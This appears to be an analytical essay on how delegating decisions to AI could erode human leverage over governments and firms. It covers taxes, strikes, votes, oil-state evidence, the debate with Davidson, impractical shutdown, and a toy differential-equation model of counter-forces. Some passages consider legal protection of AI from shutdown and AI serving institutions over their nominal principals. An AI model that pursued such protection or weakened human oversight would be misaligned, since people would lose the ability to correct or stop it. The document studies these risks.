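Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens in large part because they need them. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly to get capable workers and motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, they say, investment in education under autocrats helped bring about democracy two generations later.

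Taxes are the easiest of these needs to measure. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, much of it from wages. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) puts corporate taxes at 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten those organisations' hold on power. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason and then weaken the second. One sign of this would be a national budget that relied on AI companies the way Saudi Arabia's relies on oil for about 75% of its revenue.

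Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to the demand for human service. Parents may always want a human teacher, but a government that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. This assumes that parents' votes have already stopped mattering, which is the point in dispute.

Soldiers and police restrain governments more directly. According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers may overthrow a government that badly mistreats the people they come from, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, gave an example in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If a stranger announced on the radio that he was the new president, people could phone soldiers they know and ask whether it was true. To take power, he would have to win over many commanders, whereas with a robot army he would need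 only the administrator's access.

"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud says. Work also lets people recover if they lose their savings. Once nobody will pay for their labour, they may have no way to do so.

### Shifted burdens

Some remedies protect people from one loss by exposing them to another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Their main case is income support, which has two effects:

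*state payments → (−) hardship*

*state payments → (+) dependence on the state → (−) human leverage*

Suppose workers pay $80 of every $100 a government collects. If the government provokes a general strike, it risks most of its revenue. Now suppose that AI companies later pay $90 of every $100, and most people live on a monthly payment from the government. A strike would then threaten at most a tenth of the revenue, and the government could cut off the strikers' income. People might be richer than before and still have lost most of their bargaining power.

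Duvenaud told interviewer Rob Wiblin that such payments could also divide people. If the total is fixed, each group gains by arguing that others deserve less, and officials have to decide whose way of life to support. He conceded that people could instead campaign together for a larger total.

Kulveit and colleagues find the same problem in other remedies. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they may publish and read. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would limit that power, but it would also increase the rewards for anyone who can manipulate public opinion. These remedies can still be useful, but a map with an arrow from income support to less hardship also needs an arrow from income support to human leverage.

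### When a threat weakens the response

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes the dependence argument's pattern in other settings. Organised crime can take over a city by intimidating witnesses and bribing police, which makes the next crime harder to prosecute. HIV attacks the immune system that would otherwise fight it. In both cases the threat weakens the defences against it, so the loop is reinforcing.

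The essay divides the ability to respond into reasoning, implementation and coordination. Suppose a ministry lets an AI system assess claims for disability benefits. After some years, few officials know enough about the assessments to notice a bad pattern, which is a loss of reasoning. The ministry also no longer has the staff to take the work back, which is a loss of implementation. Coordination suffers too if claimants deal only with a chatbot and never meet one another in a waiting room. The five-step argument is mainly about what people can withhold, but people have to notice a problem before they withhold anything.

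A spiral has a critical threshold, after which the victim can no longer recover without outside help. The essay places this threshold well before the worst outcome. Long before losing everything, a cult member may be too isolated to leave. Similarly, people might still have jobs and votes when they pass the equivalent threshold with AI.

In most of these examples, however, the threat won. Immune systems defeat most infections, and federal prosecutors broke much of the Mafia's power in New York in the 1980s. The prosecutors answered to the federal government rather than the city's, which fits the essay's exception for outside help. A country that had delegated too much might likewise get help from one that hadn't, but only if Jedlička is right that countries will take different paths. The essay, by its own account, has no tight argument that most existential risks are spirals.

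### Counter-forces that need no leverage

Step 1 is false as it stands, because electricity shortages, the wage loop and reversals after AI failures can all work without human leverage.

But these counter-forces respond to the cost and quality of AI, not to people's loss of influence. Lower wages keep people in work while making them cheaper to replace, and computing power may be scarce overall yet sufficient for AI to make the most important decisions. People could therefore keep some tasks and still control nothing that matters. To defeat the dependence argument, a counter-force would have to protect people's leverage without depending on it. Energy limits work without that leverage but don't reliably protect it.

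An energy limit that protects human workers now could later give the owners of machines a reason to outbid people for energy. Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period in which goods and services get cheaper, then a more dangerous one in which the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy runs short again. A family living on an acre of land would be using resources that could run a vast number of AI systems, and others might come to see this as "criminally decadent". He compares it to property taxes that push elderly people out of houses they no longer fill. Duvenaud doesn't claim to know which resource would run short, and this scenario is far more speculative than today's wait for grid connections.

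### Voting without working

Pensioners are the obvious exception to step 2, since they evidently have political influence without being necessary to the economy. Retired people in Britain cannot strike, yet since 2011 governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Older people vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to offend them.

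However, pensioners' votes take effect because officials count the ballots, judges enforce the result, and police and soldiers obey the winner. Many of these people have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. The effect of a vote therefore depends less on the voter's job than on the jobs of those who carry out the result. Elections could work much as they do now if AI replaced every accountant, but leaders who lost an election might find it easier to stay in office if AI replaced the police and the army.

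This suggests a narrower version of step 2, in which workers lose leverage when companies delegate and voters lose it when the state does. The two are connected, because rich companies can influence elections and citizens have less power over a state that no longer needs their income tax. But workers could lose most of their leverage while voters kept most of theirs, if people continued to fill the posts that make elections binding.

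Kulveit doubts that formal power of this kind will last. He points out that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Voters could similarly keep a formal role without the power behind it. But British monarchs knew they were losing power, and taking it from them required armies. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that leading politicians had invited.

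Voters may also have less power to lose than the argument assumes. In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), David Manheim writes that even a large majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably make a company turn off a data centre, because laws protect the company. The votes of November 2026 partly support him, because they restricted new data centres but left existing ones running. If Manheim is right, AI is not the main cause of people's weak control so far, but votes are a weaker counter-force than they seem.

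### The oil-state comparison

Rentier states are the closest real test of what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces demands for accountability, and that it also pays for repression. A third possible reason was that oil wealth doesn't move people into the education and skilled jobs that often precede democracy.

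Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states might be undemocratic for older reasons, such as weak institutions that also prevented other industries from developing. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals.

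Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. If this is right, a valuable resource endangers democracy only when rulers control the money from it. Private companies currently collect most AI revenue, so AI would resemble oil more closely if governments took over those companies or taxed them heavily. Leaving the money with the companies would avoid that danger but give them more political power.

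Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with competent officials before it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and its sovereign wealth fund has grown to more than $300,000 per citizen. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that rich democracies have a good chance of staying democratic when they gain a large new source of revenue. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the curse through good government, but think few countries could do the same.

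Even Norway is only a partial test. Its government became less dependent on taxes, but it still needs people as much as before, since most Norwegians work and people staff its army, courts and oil platforms. Qatar comes closer in one respect, because citizens make up only about a tenth of the population and foreigners do most private-sector work. The citizens are wealthy but cannot vote out the emir. The foreigners have little influence either. The economy would collapse without them, but that doesn't give them leverage if they cannot act as a group, because employers can replace each one.

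Living conditions also vary widely among oil-rich countries. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's did in the early 1970s. If they are right, Oman's example weakens the case against the dependence argument, because its generosity was a response to the kind of leverage that automated security forces could remove.

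### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could help small groups seize power, thinks people would have the means and the motive to resist. Some of those who lost their wages would still own shares, land and computers, so the income AI produced would still go to people. Capable AI advisers could invest it for them and warn them of danger. Their reasons to act would grow as the danger grew, which is an objection to step 3. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few governments and AI companies could all lose power if their AI did what they wanted. He guesses that, with reliably obedient AI, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

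Kulveit replied that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights, so this defence shifts the burden to the state. He also thinks culture decides much of what rich people want, and that people with almost no money can already influence the rich online. He expects an AI system that works for an institution to serve the institution instead of the person nominally in charge. Davidson asked why that person wouldn't notice and change the system's goals.

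In 2025, Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A stock market listing would remove that barrier. Davidson replied that such barriers concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, without giving it to AI. In his interview, Duvenaud also cites the English aristocracy, who owned the land and knew many of the entrepreneurs but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This example shows that owners can fall behind in a new economy, but the people who overtook the aristocrats were also owners, which is roughly what Davidson predicts.

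David Krueger, another co-author of the paper, argued that leaders might foresee the loss and accept it. A ruler might take a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals who refused such deals could fall behind long before then. Leaders might also agree that they would all gain from stopping, but fail to agree on how to divide the gain. Davidson suspected that this scenario still required AI that didn't serve its owners' interests. Krueger replied that it did not, because the trade-off between present power and later control would exist even with obedient AI.

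Kulveit, Duvenaud and Krueger show how owners could lose power, but not that they probably would. Davidson's objection is therefore strong against the claim that everyone loses control, but it is much less reassuring for most people. A major shareholder in an AI company has strong reason to defend her own influence and may have none to defend a clerk's. People with little capital can strike, vote and protest, but these counter-forces could weaken while the shareholder grew more powerful.

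Davidson does suggest a remedy. The state would tax AI to give everyone investments, and people could spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new government payment every year. They would still depend on the state to protect their property, but a government might find it harder to confiscate property than to cut a benefit.

### More time to protest

Delegation to AI could strengthen protest at first and weaken it later. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people without jobs would have more time for activism and, if they lived on state payments, more reason for it. A country can tolerate some civil disobedience when most people have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all day, he expects the government would restrict their freedom because their protests would be too effective. Governments would also have less reason to let people move about freely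 once the economy no longer depended on them getting to work.

This is close to Kasirzadeh's surveillance loop, in which resistance leads to more control. But whether the crackdown succeeds depends on which work AI takes over first. If office jobs disappeared first, millions of people would have time to protest while human police officers could still refuse to stop them. Protest might then be more powerful than it is now. If the state had already automated surveillance and policing, the same protesters would have less chance of succeeding. Automated surveillance could come early because it takes little computing power, while robots that can police a street may take longer.

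### An off switch nobody can afford to use

The dependence argument also holds only if the loss lasts, because weak counter-forces might recover if people could take work back whenever they chose. GideonF lists eight ways that people could permanently lose influence even if developers knew how to build AI that shuts down when asked. GideonF's mentors included Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and Duvenaud, so the list fills a gap in their paper but is not independent support for it.

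One of these ways is that shutdown becomes too disruptive. A hospital could keep the legal right and the physical switch to turn off its AI, but have no one left who can schedule operations or order medicines. Another is competition, because firms that sometimes turn off their AI lose customers to firms that never do. Coordination could solve this, but each firm would gain most if its rivals turned theirs off first. People could also give up the switch deliberately. An owner might fear that hackers would use it, or legislators might decide that AI systems deserve protection from arbitrary shutdown.

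OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence against the more pessimistic of these ideas, but customers could keep using its existing models. Nobody yet knows whether a hospital or a government that had relied on AI for twenty years could stop using it for a week.

### Acting before the leverage is gone

Step 4 is a claim about timing, and nobody has measured the threshold it depends on. Kulveit and colleagues do not fully accept it. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, but they say these could lead to more lasting solutions and believe people can still intervene. Duvenaud also leaves some room for success. He puts the chance of losing almost everything he values by 2100 at 70% to 80%, an estimate that includes sudden takeovers by AI.

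People can use their leverage before they lose it. The West Coast dockworkers negotiated before containers had displaced many of them, and Governor Abbott changed his policy on data centres before Texans voted. Early leverage can also produce rules that need less leverage to maintain. Suppose a country amends its constitution so that only human officers may order the use of force against citizens, and any repeal needs two-thirds of the legislature. Supporters need a large majority to pass the rule, but afterwards slightly more than a third of legislators can block its repeal. The rule would still fail if officers and judges stopped obeying it. Legislators could use the same method to protect AI, and GideonF warns that a constitutional clause nobody can amend might give an AI system a permanent right not to be shut down.

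How urgent this is depends partly on whether waiting makes people wiser. Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, since people will understand it better as it develops and can use AI to help solve it. *Disempowerment spirals* recommends acting quickly, while doing so is still easy. Duvenaud says people coordinate badly now, while they have influence, and may later have better tools for coordination but less influence. Waiting makes sense only if understanding improves faster than leverage declines. That is probably not the case for call-centre workers, whose employers can already replace many of them. Voters may have longer, because people still fill nearly all the posts that put votes into effect.

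Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation. The writers' contract and the moratoriums on data centres suggest that some ways exist. But the backlash of 2026 was mainly about water, noise and electricity bills. It did little to keep people in the police, the courts and the civil service, or to keep governments dependent on taxes on work. Step 4 is therefore unproven, and early action has mostly failed to protect the forms of leverage that later action would need.

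### What each counter-force depends on

The speeds in this table are judgements based on the evidence for each counter-force, since nobody has measured them. "Fast" means the need can disappear once AI does the relevant work well and cheaply. "Slow" means the need can last until machines replace the officials, judges, soldiers and police it depends on.

| Counter-force | What it needs to work | How fast that need erodes |
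|---|---|---|
| Strikes and union contracts | Workers whom the employer cannot easily replace | Fast, except where a few people control a bottleneck |
| Boycotts | Customers with money and an acceptable alternative | Moderate, as income from work falls |
| Elections and local votes | Officials, courts and police who carry out the result | Slow |
| Protest and revolt | Soldiers and police who might refuse orders | Slow at first, then fast if the state automates its security forces |
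| Regulation after visible harm | Harm the public can see, and legislators who need its support | Slow for accidents, but loss of influence may never be visible enough |
| Liability | Courts that enforce judgments, and AI that makes more errors than people | Slow for the courts, fast for the difference in errors |
| Insurance exclusions | Losses that insurers cannot price or spread | Moderate, though the risk of simultaneous losses may remain |
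| Reversals after AI failures | Failures that cost more than rehiring, and trained people to rehire | Fast as AI improves and people lose skills |
| Falling wages | Pay that can fall as fast as AI prices and still cover living costs; no leverage | Fast if the price of a finished hour of AI work keeps falling |
| New tasks for people | Work that people learn sooner or do better than AI | Uncertain, but faster as AI becomes more general |
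| Demand for human-made goods and human service | Customers with income who care, and proof that a person did the work | Fast for proof in text and images, slower for work done face to face |
| Limits of energy and computing power | Physical scarcity; no leverage | Moderate, with each gain in efficiency or supply |
| Limits of capital | Investors who doubt they will profit; no leverage from the wider public | Unpredictable, since confidence can change within months |

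## A small model of what each counter-force changes

Where society ends up depends on the strength and timing of each counter-force, as well as how quickly it loses what it needs to work. A single equation can illustrate how these combine, but its numbers are not estimates. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) likewise presents its model of how people come to rely on AI as a tool for "isolating mechanisms rather than as a point forecast".

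### The equation

Let *x* be the share of important decisions that people have delegated to AI. The rest, *1 − x*, stands for human leverage, so leverage falls by one point for every point of delegation. Without counter-forces,

*dx/dt = r·x(1 − x)*

The left side is the speed at which delegation grows, and *r*, set here to 0.5 a year, scales it. Each year, AI takes over a fraction *r·x* of the decisions that people still make. That fraction rises from 5% a year when *x* is 10% to 45% when *x* is 90%. The rise represents the leverage loop and competition between firms, which both make further delegation easier. Growth slows near the end only because few decisions are left to hand over.

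Delegation then follows an S-shaped curve, taking 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 50% and 8.8 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Many empirical studies have found such curves when one technology replaces another, according to *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013). We don't know whether authority passes from people to AI in the same way.

### A brake, and a loop that needs no leverage

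Suppose a brake lowers *r* from 0.5 to 0.3. Delegation then takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90%, almost six years longer, but it still ends at 100%. A stronger brake would add more years without changing the final level, unless it reduced *r* to zero.

A balancing loop that needs no leverage adds a new term:

*dx/dt = r·x(1 − x) − b·x*

With *b* = 0.2, the loop returns AI's decisions to people at a rate of 20% a year. At first AI gains more decisions than it loses. The gains shrink as fewer decisions remain to be delegated, and they match the losses when *x = 1 − b/r*, or 60%. From 10%, delegation reaches 50% after 10.7 years and then rises slowly towards 60%. If it started above 60%, it would fall towards that level.

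The resting point depends on the ratio of *b* to *r*. If better AI doubled *r* to 1 and *b* stayed the same, delegation would settle at 80%. If *r* reached 2, it would settle at 90%. A loop of this kind keeps delegation at the same level only if it strengthens in proportion to the pressure to delegate.

### When the counter-force needs leverage

Now suppose that the counter-force works only as far as people have leverage. Its term becomes *−b·x(1 − x)*, which has the same form as the growth term, so the two combine:

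*dx/dt = (r − b)·x(1 − x)*

With *b* = 0.2, this equation is the same as the brake's, so delegation takes 14.6 years to reach 90% and ends at 100%. The counter-force responds to delegation, but it also weakens in step with the number of decisions left to delegate, so it never stops delegation from growing. This is the simplest form of the dependence argument. If *b* is greater than *r*, however, delegation shrinks from any level below 100%.

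The result also assumes that people don't try harder as they lose more. If their effort grew with *x*, the term would be *−b·x²(1 − x)*, and with *b* = 0.8, delegation would settle at 62.5%. So a counter-force that depends on leverage can still change where delegation settles, if people's effort grows fast enough to make up for the leverage they lose.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes a model with a term of this shape. Workers in the model copy more successful colleagues, which produces the same *x(1 − x)* as above. As more workers use AI, their work becomes more alike and loses value. When this effect outweighs the loss of skill from relying on AI, adoption settles at a stable mix of users and non-users under a range of conditions. This supports the mathematics but is weak evidence about politics, because the workers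 respond only to the market.

### A threshold

Some counter-forces need two things that delegation erodes. A general strike, for example, needs workers whom employers cannot replace and police who are unwilling to break it up. If each falls in proportion to *1 − x*, the strength of the strike falls with the square:

*dx/dt = r·x(1 − x) − b·x(1 − x)²*

When people have half of their leverage left, the counter-force has a quarter of its strength. With *b* = 0.2, the counter-force would only delay delegation, which would reach 90% after 11.2 years. With *b* = 0.8, delegation has a threshold at *x = 1 − r/b*, or 37.5%. It shrinks towards zero below that level and continues until it is complete above it.

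A society that starts at 35% falls to 10% in about 16 years, while one that starts at 40% reaches 90% in about 17. Each moves by only about half a percentage point in the first year, so statisticians could easily miss which way a society was heading while the change would still take little effort to reverse.

The threshold also sets a deadline for starting the counter-force. If nothing opposes delegation at first, it rises from 10% to 37.5% in 3.4 years, and the same counter-force would fail if it started any later. Here a brake can change the final outcome. With *r* at 0.3, delegation grows more slowly and the threshold rises to 62.5%, which extends the deadline to nine years. The brake can be temporary. In a society already at 50%, three and a half years of braking would bring delegation below 37.5%, and the counter-force could then keep it down without the brake.

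Researchers have found thresholds in several models of skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a learner who delegates more when AI does better, practises less and so falls further behind. Depending on the starting point, the learner ends up either highly skilled and independent or unskilled and fully reliant. If the amount of delegation is fixed in advance, the learner reaches the same end state from any starting point. Better AI moves the boundary so that more learners end up reliant. The same happens in the equation here, where raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the threshold from 37.5% to 25%. Huang and Vishnoi intend their model to show qualitative patterns and have not calibrated it to human behaviour.

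Going back to working without AI can also be harder than adopting it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population of experts who take up AI only if AI-assisted work has a higher payoff than expert work, whose payoff is set at 1. Once everyone relies on AI, they go back only if its payoff falls below 0.32. Temporarily low AI prices can therefore leave people dependent on AI after prices recover. The 0.32 threshold depends on how fast people relearn a skill, not on how fast they lose it, and doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold to 0.49. If that holds outside the model, good retraining would make delegation easier to reverse.

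### A late response

Finally, suppose the loop that needs no leverage responds to the level of delegation some years earlier. The equation then resembles one for a fishery that sets its catch by an old count of the fish. *Delay differential logistic equations with harvesting* (Berezansky, Braverman and Idels, 2004) gives conditions under which the population dies out in equations of this form.

If delegation stood at 10% until the start, then with a three-year delay it peaks at about 64% and settles at 60%. With an eight-year delay, it climbs to 86% in about year 12, falls to 32% in about year 28, and then swings less and less widely around 60%.

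*Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014) gives a formula for the longest single delay at which small swings still die out:

*arccos(−a/b) / √(b² − a²)*

Here *a*, the rate at which *x* returns to 60% without the delayed term, is 0.1 a year, and *b* is still 0.2. These values give a maximum delay of 12.1 years. If the delay is longer, delegation never settles at 60%.

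The formula applies only to small disturbances, and a rise from 10% is a large one. With a delay of nine years, the old restrictions keep reducing delegation until it reaches zero in about year 31. Legislators would presumably relax the rules long before that, so the collapse is a poor guide to real politics. The earlier peak of 88% is a more realistic warning, because a counter-force that also needed leverage might fail at that point.

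The twelve-year limit also depends on which effects are delayed, so it isn't a rule of thumb. The equation delays only the counter-force, while the shrinking supply of undelegated decisions slows growth immediately. If both effects were delayed, the limit for the same loop would be about five years, based on the condition in *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (2012).

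### The five cases compared

| Case | Change to the equation | Path from 10% | Where delegation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-force | None, *r* = 0.5 | 90% after 8.8 years | 100% |
| 1. Brake | *r* = 0.3 | 90% after 14.6 years | 100% |
| 2. Loop that needs no leverage | *−0.2x* | 50% after 10.7 years | 60% |
| 3. Loop that weakens with leverage | *−0.2x(1 − x)* | 90% after 14.6 years | 100% |
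| 4. Loop that weakens with the square of leverage | *−0.8x(1 − x)²* | Shrinks from the start | 0% from below 37.5%, 100% from above |
| 5. Case 2 with a delay | *−0.2x*, using an earlier *x* | Peaks at 64% with a three-year delay, 86% with eight | 60% after short delays; no settling beyond about 12 years, and collapse from this start at nine |

The possible outcomes resemble the regimes Chen describes for the labour share. Cases 2, 3 and 4 have different outcomes, although a feedback map would show each as a balancing loop with the same signs.

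### Which counter-force fits which case

Nobody has measured how the strength of any real counter-force changes with delegation, so these matches are judgements.

| Counter-force | Closest case | Confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | 1 | Fairly high | It speeds delegation once AI makes fewer errors than people |
| Human oversight duties | 1 | Fairly high | Oversight may become a formality |
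| Limits of energy and computing power | 2 | Moderate | Efficiency gains weaken them, and AI may still make the decisions that matter most |
| Falling wages | 2 | Moderate for tasks, low for decisions | People may keep work that carries no authority |
| Reversals after AI failures | 2 | Moderate | They become rarer as AI improves |
| Insurance exclusions | 2 | Low | Governments may cover the losses instead |
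| Demand for human-made goods and human service | 2 | Low | Customers need income, and may prefer new AI goods |
| Strikes and union contracts | 3 | Moderate | A few workers at a bottleneck may keep their leverage |
| Elections and local votes | 3 | Low | Votes may lose little force until the state itself delegates |
| Protest and revolt | 4 | Low | Nobody knows how strong the threat is |
| Regulation after visible harm | 5 | Low | It responds to harm, not to delegation |
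| Limits of capital | None | – | Lenders' confidence can speed delegation as well as slow it |

Falling wages fit case 2 only loosely, because *x* measures decisions, and a clerk who keeps her job at a lower wage may make no important ones. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds that if wages fell almost to the price of AI, the market would have corrected itself "only by impoverishing its workforce".

AI failures might do more good than the model shows. In simulations in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), periodic failures left people's abilities 2.7 times as high as without them, because people had to practise. Failures would then protect leverage as well as reduce delegation. But the size of the effect is doubtful. Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting to one observation in each of four fields. They also report that human ability collapses once AI's scores reach about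 85% of an expert's, but by their own measure GPT-4 had passed that level in March 2023.

The threat of revolt is especially hard to measure. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that shares just enough wealth to prevent a revolt. The threat determines how much the elite gives away, so the absence of revolts doesn't show that *b* is small. The concessions also last only as long as people keep up the political work behind them, which is a reason to expect this counter-force to weaken as people lose leverage.

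Regulation fits the equation least well, because the equation makes the response depend on delegation itself rather than on harm. If AI caused fewer accidents as it took over more decisions, a term based on harm would shrink as *x* grew, and regulation would do less than any of the five cases suggests.

### What the model leaves out

The equation describes one society, but countries differ. Suppose case 4 applies in two countries of equal size, one at 30% delegation and the other at 45%. Their average is 37.5%, so a model of the average would predict no change, even though delegation would shrink in the first country and grow until complete in the second. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) gives a reason to expect such differences, arguing that inequality and political instability limit automation and that very unequal countries such as South Africa and Brazil could accept less of it. Countries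 also affect one another. If those that delegate fastest outcompete the rest, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, *r* would rise even in a country that wanted to hold back.

The equation adds counter-forces together, but they can also weaken one another. Suppose two case 3 loops each have a strength of 0.3. Together they exceed *r*, so delegation shrinks. If the first loop halves the strength of the second, the total is 0.45 and delegation eventually becomes complete, though it takes 88 years to go from 10% to 90%. Income support might weaken protest in this way, but *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research in which generous welfare did not appear to soften the political backlash to earlier technologies. If AI follows that pattern, support and protest may interfere with each other less than the maps imply.

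The model's most important assumption is that leverage falls one for one with delegation. If leverage instead equals *1 − x²*, people who have delegated half of their decisions still have 75% of their leverage. A case 3 loop with *b* = 0.3 would then stop delegation at 67%, whereas under the original assumption it only delays delegation. Leverage from votes might follow this gentler curve unless governments automate the police and the army early.

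Income from work need not follow delegation closely either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the US labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, but estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering that share. Workers could then have more money for a strike fund even as employers needed them less. Governments might also create new leverage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses an arrangement meant to give people economic power comparable to that of withholding their work. If the arrangement succeeded, *x* could rise without an equal loss of leverage, and the equation would overstate the danger.
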